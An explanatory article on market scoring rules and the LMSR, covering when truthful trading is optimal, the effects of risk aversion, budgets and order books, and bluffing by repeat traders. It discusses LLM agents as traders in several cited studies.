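# Truthful belief reports by LLM agents in scoring-rule prediction markets

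## What does a market scoring rule pay for?

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payout depends on a future event. A typical contract pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so a trader who thinks the event is 70% likely and cares only about average winnings will buy below 70 cents and sell above it. The market price therefore serves as a running estimate of the event's probability, and many organisers run these markets mainly to get that estimate.

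A market scoring rule (MSR) lets traders use a prediction market without waiting for a matching buyer or seller. An automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price, takes the other side of every trade and adjusts the price with each one. It pays each trader according to how much their trade improved the market's probability. Under certain assumptions, traders earn more on average by moving the price exactly to their own belief than by moving it anywhere else. Economists worked this out with human traders in mind. Agents built on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now trade in prediction markets too, and payments that should make a person truthful may or may not do the same for them.

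### Paying a single forecaster

Suppose a weather service asks a forecaster for the probability of rain tomorrow and pays her in proportion to the probability she gave to what actually happened. If she believes rain is 70% likely and reports the probability r, her expected payment is proportional to 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r), or 0.3 + 0.4r. This is highest when r is 1, so she expects to earn the most by reporting that rain is certain instead of 70% likely.

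A proper scoring rule is a payment without this defect. Write s_i(r) for the payment when the forecaster has reported the list of probabilities r and outcome i occurs. The rule is proper if, for every belief p and every report r,

Σ p_i s_i(p) ≥ Σ p_i s_i(r).

The left side is what she expects from reporting her belief, and the right side is what she expects from reporting r. The rule is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when r = p, so she expects less from any report other than her true belief. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the idea at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952.

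Two strictly proper rules matter most here:

- the logarithmic score, s_i(r) = a_i + b ln r_i, which Good proposed;
- the quadratic score, s_i(r) = a_i + b(2r_i − Σ r_j²), which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950.

The a_i are arbitrary constants, and b is a positive number that sets the size of the payments. The Brier score that forecasters usually quote is the quadratic score reversed and rescaled. It measures squared error, so lower is better. With the constants at zero and b = 1, the forecaster who believes 0.7 expects a quadratic score of 0.58 if she reports 0.7, and 0.50 if she reports either 0.5 or 0.9. Her expected logarithmic scores for reports of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.9 are −0.61, −0.69 and −0.76.

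The quadratic score has a lower bound, but the logarithmic score does not. The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability nears zero, so a forecaster who gives zero to something that then happens owes an infinite amount. The logarithmic score also depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred, whereas the quadratic score, with three or more outcomes, depends on how the forecaster divided the remaining probability among the others.

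Under any proper scoring rule, the expected loss from misreporting is the expected score of the honest report minus that of the actual report. Under the logarithmic rule, this loss is b times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The same quantity appears below as a trader's expected profit.

### From one forecaster to a market

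A scoring rule assesses each person separately, so an organiser who pays ten experts this way gets ten forecasts and no agreed method of merging them. An ordinary prediction market produces a single forecast, often a good one. Markets inside Hewlett-Packard beat the company's official printer-sales forecasts six times out of eight. But every trade needs someone on each side. If one person knows something about an event, and everyone else knows that they themselves know nothing, nobody will trade with the informed person and the price will never reflect the information.

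The economist Robin Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, set these two problems side by side and proposed a mechanism that avoids both, which he described as a "sequentially shared" scoring rule. The market always holds a current forecast. Anyone may replace it with a new one, on condition that they pay the score of the old forecast and collect the score of their own. If outcome i occurs, a trader who changed the forecast from r to r′ receives

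s_i(r′) − s_i(r).

So an MSR pays for the change in the score. A trader who leaves the forecast unchanged gets nothing, however accurate it turns out to be. A trader who lowered the probability of the actual outcome has to pay, so Hanson's design makes each trader deposit the most they could lose. The trader has no control over the old forecast r, so their report affects only the first term. A single trade therefore gives the trader the same incentive to report honestly as the underlying scoring rule does.

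Each trader in effect pays off the one before, so the intermediate scores cancel. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) shows that the market maker's total payment therefore depends only on the first and last forecasts. A thousand traders cost the market maker no more than one trader who makes the same final forecast. With the logarithmic score and n outcomes that start out equally likely, the market maker loses most when the final forecast gives probability 1 to the true outcome. That loss is b ln 1 − b ln(1/n) = b ln n. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (Chen and Pennock, 2012) notes that the quadratic rule also has a bound, (n − 1)b/n.

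This possible loss is a subsidy that gives informed people a reason to trade. In a market where traders only win from each other, a rational trader has reason to suspect that anyone willing to take the other side knows more than they do, and should stay out. With the subsidy, traders can also win money from the organiser, who is prepared to lose up to b ln n.

### Shares and probabilities

The logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) is the MSR that uses the logarithmic score. A trader who changes the probability of the eventual outcome from p to p′ receives b ln(p′/p). Hanson favoured it partly for markets that cover many linked events. A bet on rain on Tuesday given rain on Monday does not change the market's probability of rain on Monday, and no other MSR has this property when there are three or more outcomes.

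Most people who have used an LMSR market never typed in a probability. They bought shares. The market maker offers one kind of share for each outcome, and each share of the winning outcome pays one dollar. Let q_i be the number of shares of outcome i that traders hold. The market maker keeps track of a cost function,

C(q) = b ln(Σ e^(q_j/b)),

and charges a trader whose order changes the holdings from q to q′ the difference, C(q′) − C(q). A sale produces a negative charge, meaning that the trader receives money. The price of a very small purchase is the slope of this function,

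p_i = e^(q_i/b) / Σ e^(q_j/b).

These prices are always positive and sum to one, so they can serve as probabilities.

Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*, give both descriptions of the LMSR and note that they pay the same. The reason takes two lines. Taking logarithms in the price formula and multiplying by b gives b ln p_i = q_i − C(q). Writing this down after a trade and subtracting the same line from before it gives

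b ln(p′_i/p_i) = (q′_i − q_i) − (C(q′) − C(q)).

The left side is the LMSR's payment for changing a probability. The right side is the payout on the shares the trader has just bought, minus what they cost. Buying shares in this market always changes the forecast, so the two sides describe the same act.

In a market on a yes-or-no question with b = 100 and no shares outstanding, the price of Yes is 0.5. A trader believes the probability is 0.7 and wants to move the price there. The price formula gives 0.7 when q_Yes is 100 × ln(0.7/0.3), so the trader must buy 84.7 Yes shares. They cost 100 ln(e^0.847 + 1) − 100 ln 2, or 51.1 dollars, an average of about 60 cents a share because the price rises during the purchase.

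| | If Yes | If No |
|---|---|---|
| Payout on 84.7 Yes shares | 84.7 | 0 |
| Charge for the shares | −51.1 | −51.1 |
| Profit | 33.6 | −51.1 |
| The same profit as a change in score | 100 ln(0.7/0.5) | 100 ln(0.3/0.5) |

A trader who believes the probability is 0.7 expects a profit of 0.7 × 33.6 − 0.3 × 51.1, or about 8.2 dollars. This expected profit equals 100 times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the belief and the old price. A trader who believes the probability is 0.5 and makes the same trade expects to lose about 8.7 dollars.

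If a second trader then moves the price from 0.7 to 0.9 and the answer is Yes, the second trader makes 25.1 dollars and the first still makes 33.6. The market maker pays out 58.8 dollars in total, the same amount it would pay a single trader who moved the price from 0.5 to 0.9. It can lose at most 100 ln 2, or 69.3 dollars.

Moving the price from 0.9 to 0.99 costs 230 dollars. The trader makes a profit of 9.5 dollars if right and loses the 230 dollars if wrong. Traders who habitually overstate their confidence will therefore lose heavily at prices near certainty, provided that their trades match the confidence they state.

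The constant b, the liquidity parameter, scales all of these figures. At b = 10, moving the price from 0.5 to 0.7 means buying 8.5 shares for 5.1 dollars, and the honest trader expects to make 82 cents. A small b costs the organiser little, but a few purchases move the price sharply and traders gain little from being right. With a very large b, even heavy trading hardly moves the price. Chen and Pennock (2010), in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, called the choice of b "more art than science", when Microsoft and Yahoo! were among the companies running LMSR markets.

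### An LLM as a trader

An LLM writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software then draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. An answer such as "buy 40 shares" or "0.7" is therefore a random draw from a distribution over possible answers, and asking the same question twice can produce two different numbers.

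A setting called temperature controls how widely the draws spread. A temperature of T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If a model gives 60% to "buy" and 40% to "hold" at T = 1, the split becomes roughly 69 to 31 at T = 0.5 and 55 to 45 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the model should in principle always pick the most likely token, but Anthropic warns in its *Glossary* that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature 0. Researchers also can't always choose the temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* instructs developers to leave it out of their requests to those models.

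Temperature affects how similar the answers from several copies of a model are, as well as how consistent one copy's answers are. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) found that when copies of the small model Llama 3.1 8B answered true-or-false style questions, the correlation between their errors fell from 0.85 at temperature 0.3 to 0.54 at temperature 1.

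The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers fit the model to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank sample answers and further training makes the model favour the kind they ranked higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same aim but trains the model on the preferences directly. Post-training also narrows the spread of answers. Begin and colleagues found that the error correlation between copies of the 8B model Tulu 3 was 0.56 before DPO and 0.80 after.

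A trader also needs to remember what it has done, but an LLM keeps nothing from one call to the next. It can use only what it learned in training and the text in its prompt. A chatbot appears to remember a conversation because the software resends the whole conversation each time. Similarly, a program has to give a trading agent a record of its past actions at every turn.

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) describes this setup for an LMSR market with b = 100. Three agents take turns, each starting with 1,000 pounds. On each turn, the program writes a new prompt with the rules of the market, the agent's private information, an explanation of Yes and No shares, the trading history and the agent's current holdings. The prompt also states a goal, either to maximise the payoff of the current round or to maximise the payoff of all the rounds in which the agent trades. To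 keep the results from depending on the models' arithmetic, the program calculates how far various purchases and sales would move the price and lists the results in the prompt. The model replies with an order to buy, sell or hold and a private justification, and in some markets it adds a public comment. The program executes the order and moves to the next agent. In later rounds, the program shows each agent its own earlier justifications, which gives it additional memory.

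Agents on commercial exchanges work in a similar loop. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), six models each had $10,000 on the exchange Kalshi, a web search tool, and a turn every 15 to 45 minutes. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) replays market data to an agent that starts each step with no memory of the last and receives a text summary of its cash, its positions and the best current quotes. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) prompts its Polymarket agent to compare its own probability with the market's before dividing its money among the contracts. Kalshi and Polymarket match orders between traders, so an order may go unfilled. An LMSR market maker fills every order at once, which Galanis considers an advantage for agents that cannot wait.

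The code that connects a model to the market can also determine how a belief becomes a trade. Begin and colleagues, who also used an LMSR with b = 100, had each model state only an answer and a confidence. If the confidence exceeded the price, their code bet a share of the agent's wealth equal to the difference, up to a cap. An agent with 100 dollars and a confidence of 0.7, facing a price of 0.5, would spend 20 dollars and leave the price at about 0.59. Moving the price to 0.7 would have taken 51.1 dollars, which the agent could afford. Under this rule, even an honest statement of confidence does not bring the price to the agent's belief. Begin and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is a heuristic and not the optimal strategy for an LMSR.

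## For whom is truthful trading the best strategy?

In *Gaming Prediction Markets*, Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010) define "truthful betting" as immediately moving the market's probability to the one the trader believes. In an MSR, this is the best strategy for someone who will trade only once and cares only about average profit. Each step of the short proof depends on an assumption that may not hold for a real trader.

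### The proof for a single trade

A trader believes that the outcomes have probabilities p. The market's forecast is r, and the trader may replace it with any forecast r′. The expected profit is

Σ p_i [s_i(r′) − s_i(r)] = Σ p_i s_i(r′) − Σ p_i s_i(r).

The last sum does not contain r′, so the trader cannot change it and maximises profit by maximising the sum before it. That sum is the expected score of a forecaster who believes p and reports r′. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, it is highest only when r′ = p, so the best trade moves the price to p.

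A reader can check this last step directly for the logarithmic score. Reporting r′ instead of p changes the expected score by b Σ p_i ln(r′_i/p_i). For any positive x, ln x is at most x − 1, with equality only when x = 1. The change is therefore at most b Σ (r′_i − p_i), which is zero because both sets of probabilities sum to one. Since equality requires r′ = p, every other report has a lower expected score.

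The size of the profit follows too. Write D(p‖r) = Σ p_i ln(p_i/r_i) for the relative entropy, which is another name for the Kullback-Leibler divergence. A trader who moves an LMSR from r to r′ expects to make

b [D(p‖r) − D(p‖r′)].

The trader earns money, on average, by moving the market's forecast closer to their own belief. Moving it all the way reduces the remaining distance, D(p‖r′), to zero and earns b D(p‖r) on average.

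With b = 100, a trader who believes the probability is 0.7 expects to earn 8.2 dollars by moving the price to 0.7 from 0.5, 58.3 dollars by moving it from 0.2, and 15.4 dollars by moving it from 0.9. In all three cases, a new price of 0.7 gives the highest expected profit. A trader who narrowly misses 0.7 loses little. Starting from 0.5, the trader gives up 56 cents of expected profit by stopping at 0.65 and 64 cents by overshooting to 0.75.

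### Dominant, given a belief

A dominant strategy is best for an agent whatever the other agents do. Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008), in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers*, write that truthful reporting is a dominant strategy for "a myopic risk-neutral trader". A myopic trader maximises the profit of the current trade and ignores later ones, and a risk-neutral trader cares only about the average profit. The claim is right because other traders cannot change which report is best. Earlier traders determined r, which appears only in the part of the profit that the trader cannot change. Later traders cannot affect the payment, because it depends only on r, r′ and the outcome.

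But the proof takes the belief p as given, and a sensible trader often uses earlier trades to form that belief. The scoring rule does not prevent mistakes in doing so. An example adapted from Conitzer's *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory* shows how this can go wrong. Ana and Ben each see one coin, and the market asks whether the two coins match. Ben's coin had a 51% chance of landing heads. If Ana sees heads, she believes that the coins match with probability 0.51 and buys. If she sees tails, she believes 0.49 and sells. Ben can work out her coin from the direction of her trade, compare it with his own and move the price close to 0 or 1.

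Now suppose that both coins show heads, but Ana sells, moving the price to 0.49. Ben concludes that she saw tails and moves the price down to 0.01. With b = 100, he loses 389 dollars when the market settles. Ben reported his belief honestly, and his trade was good given that belief, but he wrongly assumed that Ana had been honest too. She was bluffing, which means trading against her own information to mislead later traders. She profits from the bluff only if she can trade again after Ben.

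Honest reports can also fail to reveal what traders know. If Ben's coin is fair, each of them believes 0.5 whatever their own coin shows. Neither has a reason to trade, so the price stays at 0.5, although together they know the answer.

So it matters whether "truthful" refers to a trader's belief or to the private information behind it. Economists call a mechanism incentive compatible if truthful reporting is optimal in it, and they distinguish several versions according to what each agent may assume about the others:

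- Dominant-strategy: truthful reporting is best whatever the others know and whatever they report.
- Ex-post: truthful reporting is best whatever the others know, as long as they report it truthfully.
- Ex-interim: truthful reporting is best on average over what the others might know, given the agent's own information and again as long as the others are truthful.
- Equilibrium: truthful reporting is best for each agent if the others are truthful too. When agents move several times, economists usually require a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which every agent's strategy is best from each point onwards and agents update their beliefs by Bayes' rule wherever it applies.

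Conitzer studies a mechanism much like an MSR in which each agent trades once. Agents report their private information rather than a probability, a program calculates the probability after each report, and each agent receives the change in score. The mechanism is ex-interim incentive compatible but not ex-post incentive compatible. Suppose an agent's own information implies a probability of 0.7, and the next agent's information would raise it to 0.9. If the first agent learned what the next one knew, it would want to report both pieces of information and collect the payment for moving the probability to 0.9.

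An organiser can get the ex-post version by scoring everyone on the final forecast. One of Conitzer's mechanisms pays every agent the same final score, which rewards people who know nothing as much as the experts. Another subtracts the score the forecast would have had without the agent's report. Both need a model of everything agents might know and a prior probability for each possibility. As Conitzer points out, organisers run prediction markets to obtain such probabilities. One-shot wagering mechanisms, in which everyone submits a probability at the same time, avoid that requirement.

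When people can trade repeatedly in an MSR, truthful betting is no longer a dominant strategy, even for a given belief. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues show that it can still be an equilibrium, depending on how the traders' information is related.

### What the proof assumes

The proof needs six assumptions about the trader, and an LLM agent may fail any of them.

| Assumption | Its role in the proof | Later question that tests it |
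|---|---|---|
| One settled belief | There is a single p to report | Does an LLM agent hold one probability to report? |
| Profit is the goal | The trader picks r′ to maximise the payment | Does market profit act as an incentive for an LLM? |
| Risk neutrality | Only the average payment matters | Do LLM agents bet in line with the probabilities they state? |
| Enough money | The trader can afford every r′ | What happened when LLM agents traded against a scoring-rule market maker? |
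| A single trade, or the last one | The choice of r′ has no effect on later profits | When does a trader who can trade again gain by misleading others? |
| No outside stake | The trader gains nothing from the price or the outcome beyond the market's payment | What if the agent has a stake outside the market? |

Risk aversion and lack of money both tend to make a trader stop before the price reaches their belief. Theory can predict how far short they will stop.

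### Traders who dislike risk

Economists often model a cautious trader as someone who maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth. For this trader, losing 50 dollars is worse than winning 50 dollars is good. Suppose the trader has wealth W and believes that Yes has probability p. They move an LMSR's price from r to x. Their wealth afterwards is

W_Y = W + b ln(x/r) if the answer is Yes,

W_N = W + b ln((1 − x)/(1 − r)) if it is No.

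The trader picks x to maximise p ln W_Y + (1 − p) ln W_N. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives

p b/(x W_Y) = (1 − p) b/((1 − x) W_N),

which rearranges to

x/(1 − x) = [p/(1 − p)] × (W_N/W_Y).

The left side is the market's odds on Yes. The right side is the trader's own odds on Yes, multiplied by the ratio of their wealth after No to their wealth after Yes. A trader who has bought Yes shares will be poorer after No than after Yes, so the ratio is below one and the market's odds end up below the trader's own.

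Suppose a trader with 100 dollars and a belief of 0.7 faces a price of 0.5 in a market with b = 100. At x = 0.60, the left side of the equation is 1.50 and the right side is 1.53, so the trader still wants to buy more. At x = 0.61, the left side is 1.56 and the right side is 1.46, so the trader has bought too much. The two sides are equal just above x = 0.602. The trader therefore buys about 42 shares, half as many as a risk-neutral trader would, and stands to win 18.6 dollars or lose 22.9. Anyone who reads the new price as this trader's belief will be wrong by about ten percentage points. An observer who knew the trader's wealth and attitude to risk could solve the equation for the belief and recover 0.7, but organisers rarely know either.

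A second trader with the same belief and another 100 dollars would then move the price to about 0.65. Several cautious traders who agree can therefore move the price closer to their shared belief than one can alone.

Only the ratio of wealth to b affects where the trader stops. With 1,000 dollars and b = 100, the trader stops near 0.68. Galanis gave each LLM agent the same ratio, with 1,000 pounds and b = 100. An organiser could get a trader with 100 dollars to stop at the same point by cutting b to 10, but the trader would then expect to make less than a dollar from the trade.

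An organiser can remove the effect of risk aversion by paying in lottery tickets, so that a better score means a higher chance of winning a fixed prize. Anyone who prefers a higher chance of the prize to a lower one then behaves as if risk-neutral. Fortnow and Sami (2018), in *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules*, credit Franklin Allen with applying the idea to forecasters, and note that Stanko Dimitrov and colleagues extended it to a sequence of traders. But in that extension, expected profits shrink exponentially as the number of traders grows. Dimitrov and colleagues also proved that no mechanism designed for every degree of risk aversion can avoid this.

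### Traders who run out of money

Because traders must deposit the most they could lose, their money limits how far they can move the price. With b = 100, a trader with 30 dollars can push the price from 0.5 to at most 0.63. A risk-neutral trader will go to that limit whether they believe the probability is 0.7 or 0.9, because each step towards their belief adds to their expected profit. The price moves in the right direction, but even an observer who knows the trader's budget can't tell which of these beliefs the trader holds. Galanis's agents did not face this problem at the start, since 1,000 pounds is enough to push the price from 0.5 to above 0.9999.

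With three or more outcomes, a budget can lead a trader to move an outcome's probability past their own belief. Suppose an LMSR with b = 100 starts with three equally likely outcomes, and a trader with 50 dollars believes the probabilities are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The budget prevents the trader from reducing any probability below 0.20. Within that limit, the trade with the highest expected profit sets the forecast to 0.53, 0.27 and 0.20. This lowers the middle outcome from 0.33 to 0.27, although the trader believes its probability is 0.30. Moving straight towards the belief until the budget ran out would have given 0.48, 0.31 and 0.20, with about 70 cents less expected profit.

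Fortnow and Sami prove that this problem extends beyond the logarithmic score. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule that meets some mild smoothness conditions will always lead traders with limited budgets straight towards their beliefs. They also prove that, for some budgets, a whole region of beliefs leads to the same forecast. In the example above, a trader with only 20 dollars produces the forecast (0.45, 0.27, 0.27) whether their belief is (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) or (0.80, 0.05, 0.15).

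In their remedy, the Scaled Scoring Mechanism, each trader submits a forecast and a deposit m. M is the largest possible loss on any permitted trade. The market moves only a fraction λ of the way to the trader's forecast, where λ is the smaller of m/M and 1. (The manuscript has "max" in this formula, but its explanation requires the smaller number.) The trader receives λ times what an ordinary MSR would pay for moving the whole way. Since λ multiplies the entire payment, it does not affect which forecast is best, so the trader should report their belief. A larger deposit can only raise the expected profit, so they should deposit everything they have.

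For a quadratic rule with b = 100 and two outcomes, M is 200 dollars. A trader with 50 dollars who believes the probability is 0.7 will therefore move the price from 0.5 to 0.55, a quarter of the way to 0.7. Anyone who knows the deposit can calculate the trader's belief from the new price. In an ordinary quadratic MSR, the same trader could afford to move the price all the way to 0.7, since that risks only 48 dollars. Fortnow and Sami accept that each price contains less of the trader's information, but later traders can recover all of it.

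The mechanism works only for people who trade once, and it assumes that nobody can deposit more than they own. Lending could break that assumption. In the example, the trader can lose at most 12 of the 50 dollars, so a lender might safely advance money against the rest of the deposit. Some prediction markets offer credit. Manifold, a play-money site, lends to users against their existing positions, up to three times their equity for its top subscribers.

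### Other automated market makers

The one-trade result does not depend on the logarithm. It holds for the MSR built on any strictly proper scoring rule, and for the wider family of market makers that charge according to a convex cost function C. Suppose a trader buys d_i shares of each outcome i when the outstanding shares are q. The expected profit is

Σ p_i d_i − [C(q + d) − C(q)].

Because C is convex, the profit is highest where the slope of the profit is zero. The price of outcome i is the slope of C in the direction of i, so at the best trade each outcome's price equals the trader's probability for that outcome. Here too, the trader does not need to know how the market reached q.

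Frongillo, Papireddygari and Waggoner (2024), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of CFMMs and Equivalence to Prediction Markets*, connect these markets to the ones that cryptocurrency exchanges use. A constant-function market maker (CFMM) holds reserves of several assets and accepts any trade that leaves a given function of the reserves unchanged. Uniswap, the best-known example, keeps the product of two reserves constant. Frongillo and colleagues show that every CFMM with a concave, increasing function is equivalent to a cost-function prediction market, and so to a proper scoring rule. The equivalence relies on replacing each dollar of cash with one Yes share and one No share, which together always pay a dollar.

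For instance, suppose a pool starts with 100 Yes shares and 100 No shares, for a product of 10,000. A trader pays in 52.8 dollars, which adds 52.8 shares of each kind. The trader then receives 87.3 Yes shares from the pool, which returns the product to 10,000. The price of Yes, which is the No shares' fraction of the pool, rises from 0.5 to 0.7.

The market makers in this family all give an honest trader the same best price, but they differ in how much is at stake.

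| | Quadratic MSR, b = 100 | LMSR, b = 100 | Constant product, 100 shares of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving 0.5 to 0.7: profit if right | 32.0 | 33.6 | 34.5 |
| Loss if wrong | 48.0 | 51.1 | 52.8 |
| Expected profit at a belief of 0.7 | 8.0 | 8.2 | 8.3 |
| Moving 0.9 to 0.99: profit if right | 2.0 | 9.5 | 23.3 |
| Loss if wrong | 34.0 | 230 | 695 |
| Most the market maker can lose | 50 | 69.3 | 100 |

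The three markets are almost interchangeable for probabilities in the middle of the range. Near certainty, an overconfident trader risks 20 times as much in the constant-product market as in the quadratic one.

Conversely, Frongillo and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an automated market maker for shares and cash must be a cost-function market if it is incentive compatible and traders cannot gain by splitting up a trade. Truthful reporting is strictly best only if the market has a single price in every state and that price can get arbitrarily close to any probability. The result does not apply to markets with transaction fees, because a trader will stop buying once the gap between price and belief no longer covers the fee.

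### Why an order book lacks the guarantee

Polymarket and Kalshi match traders through an order book, a list of offers to buy or sell at stated prices. According to Polymarket's *Prices & Orderbook*, a new market has no price until two traders' offers add up to a dollar, for example 60 cents for Yes and 40 cents for No. The exchange turns that dollar into one Yes share and one No share, so the two traders fund the payout between them. An unmatched order stays on Polymarket's book until somebody accepts it. Polymarket US, the American exchange, fills the best-priced orders first and, among orders at the same price, the oldest first.

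An MSR offers shares at every price between 0 and 1, so a buyer only has to decide at what price to stop. An order book has gaps between its prices. In the example in Kalshi's *The Orderbook*, the cheapest Yes contracts on sale cost 74 cents and the highest bid is 71 cents. A trader who puts the probability at 0.73 has no immediate profitable trade. One who puts it at 0.90 and buys 100 contracts leaves the price unchanged, because 5,010 contracts are on sale at 74 cents. If this trader buys all of them and the next offer is at 95 cents, they will stop buying, and their last trade will have been at 74 cents rather than 90.

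The displayed price can also move without a trade. Polymarket displays the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer, or the last traded price if the two are more than ten cents apart. With a bid at 34 cents and an offer at 40, it displays 37%. A new bid at 39 cents raises this to 39.5%, and the bidder may be able to cancel before anyone trades. In an MSR, a trader can change the forecast only by taking on a bet at the new odds.

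The more basic problem is that traders in an order book choose the prices they offer. Someone who believes 0.70 and bids 70 cents makes nothing on average from each share they buy. A bid of 60 cents would make ten cents a share, but Kalshi warns that such an order might never trade. If the 60-cent bid has a 50% chance of finding a seller and a 65-cent bid has a 90% chance, the 60-cent bid is better, with an expected profit of 5 cents a share against 4.5. If the 60-cent bid has only a 40% chance, the 65-cent bid is better. The best bid depends on what other people will do, so there is no dominant strategy, even for a risk-neutral trader with a single order to place. This calculation also assumes that the bidder learns nothing from finding a seller, but someone willing to sell at 60 cents may well know something the bidder does not.

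The same suspicion can stop trade in a market without a subsidy. Adding uninformed traders makes trade possible, but Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues point out that a trader who alone holds a piece of information then does better to release it gradually through many trades than to reveal it at once. Hassoun notes in a thesis on prediction markets that people with moderate beliefs often leave no visible orders in thinly traded order books, so the book shows only some of the traders' opinions.

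Manifold combines the two systems, filling a bet from other users' limit orders first and then from an automated market maker. Manifold's *Guide to Market Types* describes the market maker the site adopted for yes-or-no questions in 2022, a CFMM modelled on Uniswap that weights the two reserves by the probability the question's creator chose. Heidari, Lahaie and colleagues develop an algorithm for a similar hybrid in *Integrating Market Makers, Limit Orders, and Continuous Trade* and test it in simulations with predictions from the 2008 US presidential election. On Manifold, the one-trade argument still works for a risk-neutral user who bets immediately and has enough mana, the site's currency. The limit orders and the market maker together offer shares all the way up to the user's belief, so the user does best to buy until the price reaches it. A user who posts a limit order instead has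 to guess who will accept it, just as on Kalshi or Polymarket.

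## When does a trader who can trade again gain by misleading others?

The one-trade proof treats the price a trader starts from as fixed. For someone who trades twice, this holds only for the first trade. Suppose Ana moves the forecast from r₀ to r₁, Ben moves it to r₂, and Ana then moves it to r₃. If outcome i occurs, Ana receives

[s_i(r₁) − s_i(r₀)] + [s_i(r₃) − s_i(r₂)].

Ben chooses r₂ after seeing r₁, so Ana's first trade can change the last term as well as the first. She wants r₂ to score badly because the market pays her for improving on it.

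Ana's and Ben's payments add up to s_i(r₃) − s_i(r₀). If Ana's last trade will take the price to the same well-informed value whatever happened earlier, this total is fixed, so any reduction in Ben's profit raises hers by the same amount. Ban (2018), in *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions*, proves that when Ben trades honestly and believes Ana, her best first trade minimises his expected profit. That trade is sometimes honest and sometimes far from honest.

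### A bluff that costs six cents

In Conitzer's market on matching coins, Ana's coin was fair and Ben's had a 51% chance of landing heads. Suppose b = 100, the price starts at 0.50, and nobody can move it below 0.01 or above 0.99. Ana sees heads, so she believes there is a 51% chance that the coins match.

If Ana sells and moves the price to 0.49, she expects to lose 100 × [0.51 ln(0.49/0.50) + 0.49 ln(0.51/0.50)], or about six cents. Ben takes her sale as honest, so he moves the price to the wrong limit. Ana infers what his coin shows from the direction of his trade, then moves the price to the opposite limit and makes 100 ln(0.99/0.01), or about 460 dollars.

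| Average profit when Ana sees heads | Ana is honest | Ana bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's first trade | 0.02 | −0.06 |
| Ben's trade | 68.29 | −391.14 |
| Ana's second trade | 0 | 459.51 |
| Total from the market maker | 68.31 | 68.31 |

The market maker pays the same total in both columns, so almost all of Ana's gain comes from Ben. The closing price is also the same, so an organiser who looked only at that price would not detect the bluff. But anyone who relied on the price between Ben's trade and Ana's second trade would have been badly misled.

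Ana needs money as well as a second turn. The market maker requires her to deposit the 460 dollars she would lose if she were wrong, even though she is certain to win. Galanis's LLM agents started with enough money to make this trade.

### When Ben expects bluffs

Ben loses so much because he assumes Ana's trade reflects her coin. Suppose instead that he thinks it does so with probability μ. If she buys, he moves the price to μ when he has heads and to 1 − μ when he has tails. Unless μ is one half, Ana can still work out his coin from his trade and then move the price to the correct limit.

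Her second trade now earns 100 ln(0.99/μ) if her first was honest, and 100 ln(0.99/(1 − μ)) if it was a bluff. At μ = 0.6, these are about $50 and $91. The bluff costs her only eight cents compared with an honest first trade, so if Ben trusts her 60% of the time, she should always bluff. Bluffing stops being more profitable only when the difference between the two payments falls to eight cents, at μ = 0.5002.

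This gives an equilibrium, provided that Ben would treat any other price from Ana as uninformative. Ana moves the price to 0.51 or 0.49 and bluffs 49.98% of the time. Ben knows this and moves the price to 0.5002 or 0.4998, which reveals his coin. Ana makes about 68 dollars and Ben about two cents, whereas these profits were reversed when both traded honestly. Neither trader holds a mistaken belief in this equilibrium, but the price carries almost no information until Ana's last trade.

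Ana would gain nothing by waiting. If she stayed silent, Ben would believe 0.5 whatever his coin showed, so he would not trade and she would never learn what he knew. In most markets where traders hold independent information, however, silence works better than bluffing.

### Racing to trade and waiting to trade

*Bluffing and Strategic Reticence in Prediction Markets*, by Chen, Reeves and colleagues, uses "strategic reticence" to mean withholding information by trading late, trading only part of the way to one's belief, or not trading at all. Whether a trader prefers honesty, reticence or bluffing depends on how their information relates to everyone else's.

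Suppose first that a yes-or-no market starts at 0.5 with b = 100. Ana and Ben each have a tip that is right 80% of the time, and the errors in their tips are independent. Ana trades first, then Ben, then Ana again.

- If Ana trades honestly at once, she expects to make 19.3 dollars. Ben then makes 12.6, and nothing remains for her second turn.
- If she waits, Ben makes the 19.3 dollars and she makes 12.6.
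- If she bluffs and Ben believes her, she loses 63.9 dollars on her first trade and recovers only 56.0 on her second.

Honesty is best here. The two tips are substitutes: each is worth less once the other is reflected in the market price, so both traders want to trade first.

Now suppose that Ana and Ben each see the result of a separate fair coin toss, and the market asks whether both coins show heads. The price starts at 0.25. If Ana trades honestly at once, she expects to make 21.6 dollars and Ben expects to make 34.7. If she waits for Ben to trade first, the two amounts are swapped. The coins are complements, because each is worth more when combined with the other, so both traders want to go last.

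Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues prove general results for the LMSR that correspond to these two cases. In the first case, the traders' signals (their private information) are independent given the outcome. In the paper's example, a product has a 1% chance of breaking in the first month if it is made from good materials and a 10% chance if it is made from poor ones. Someone who knows the materials learns nothing about one customer's experience from another's. In the second case, the signals are unconditionally independent and together help determine the outcome, as votes determine an election.

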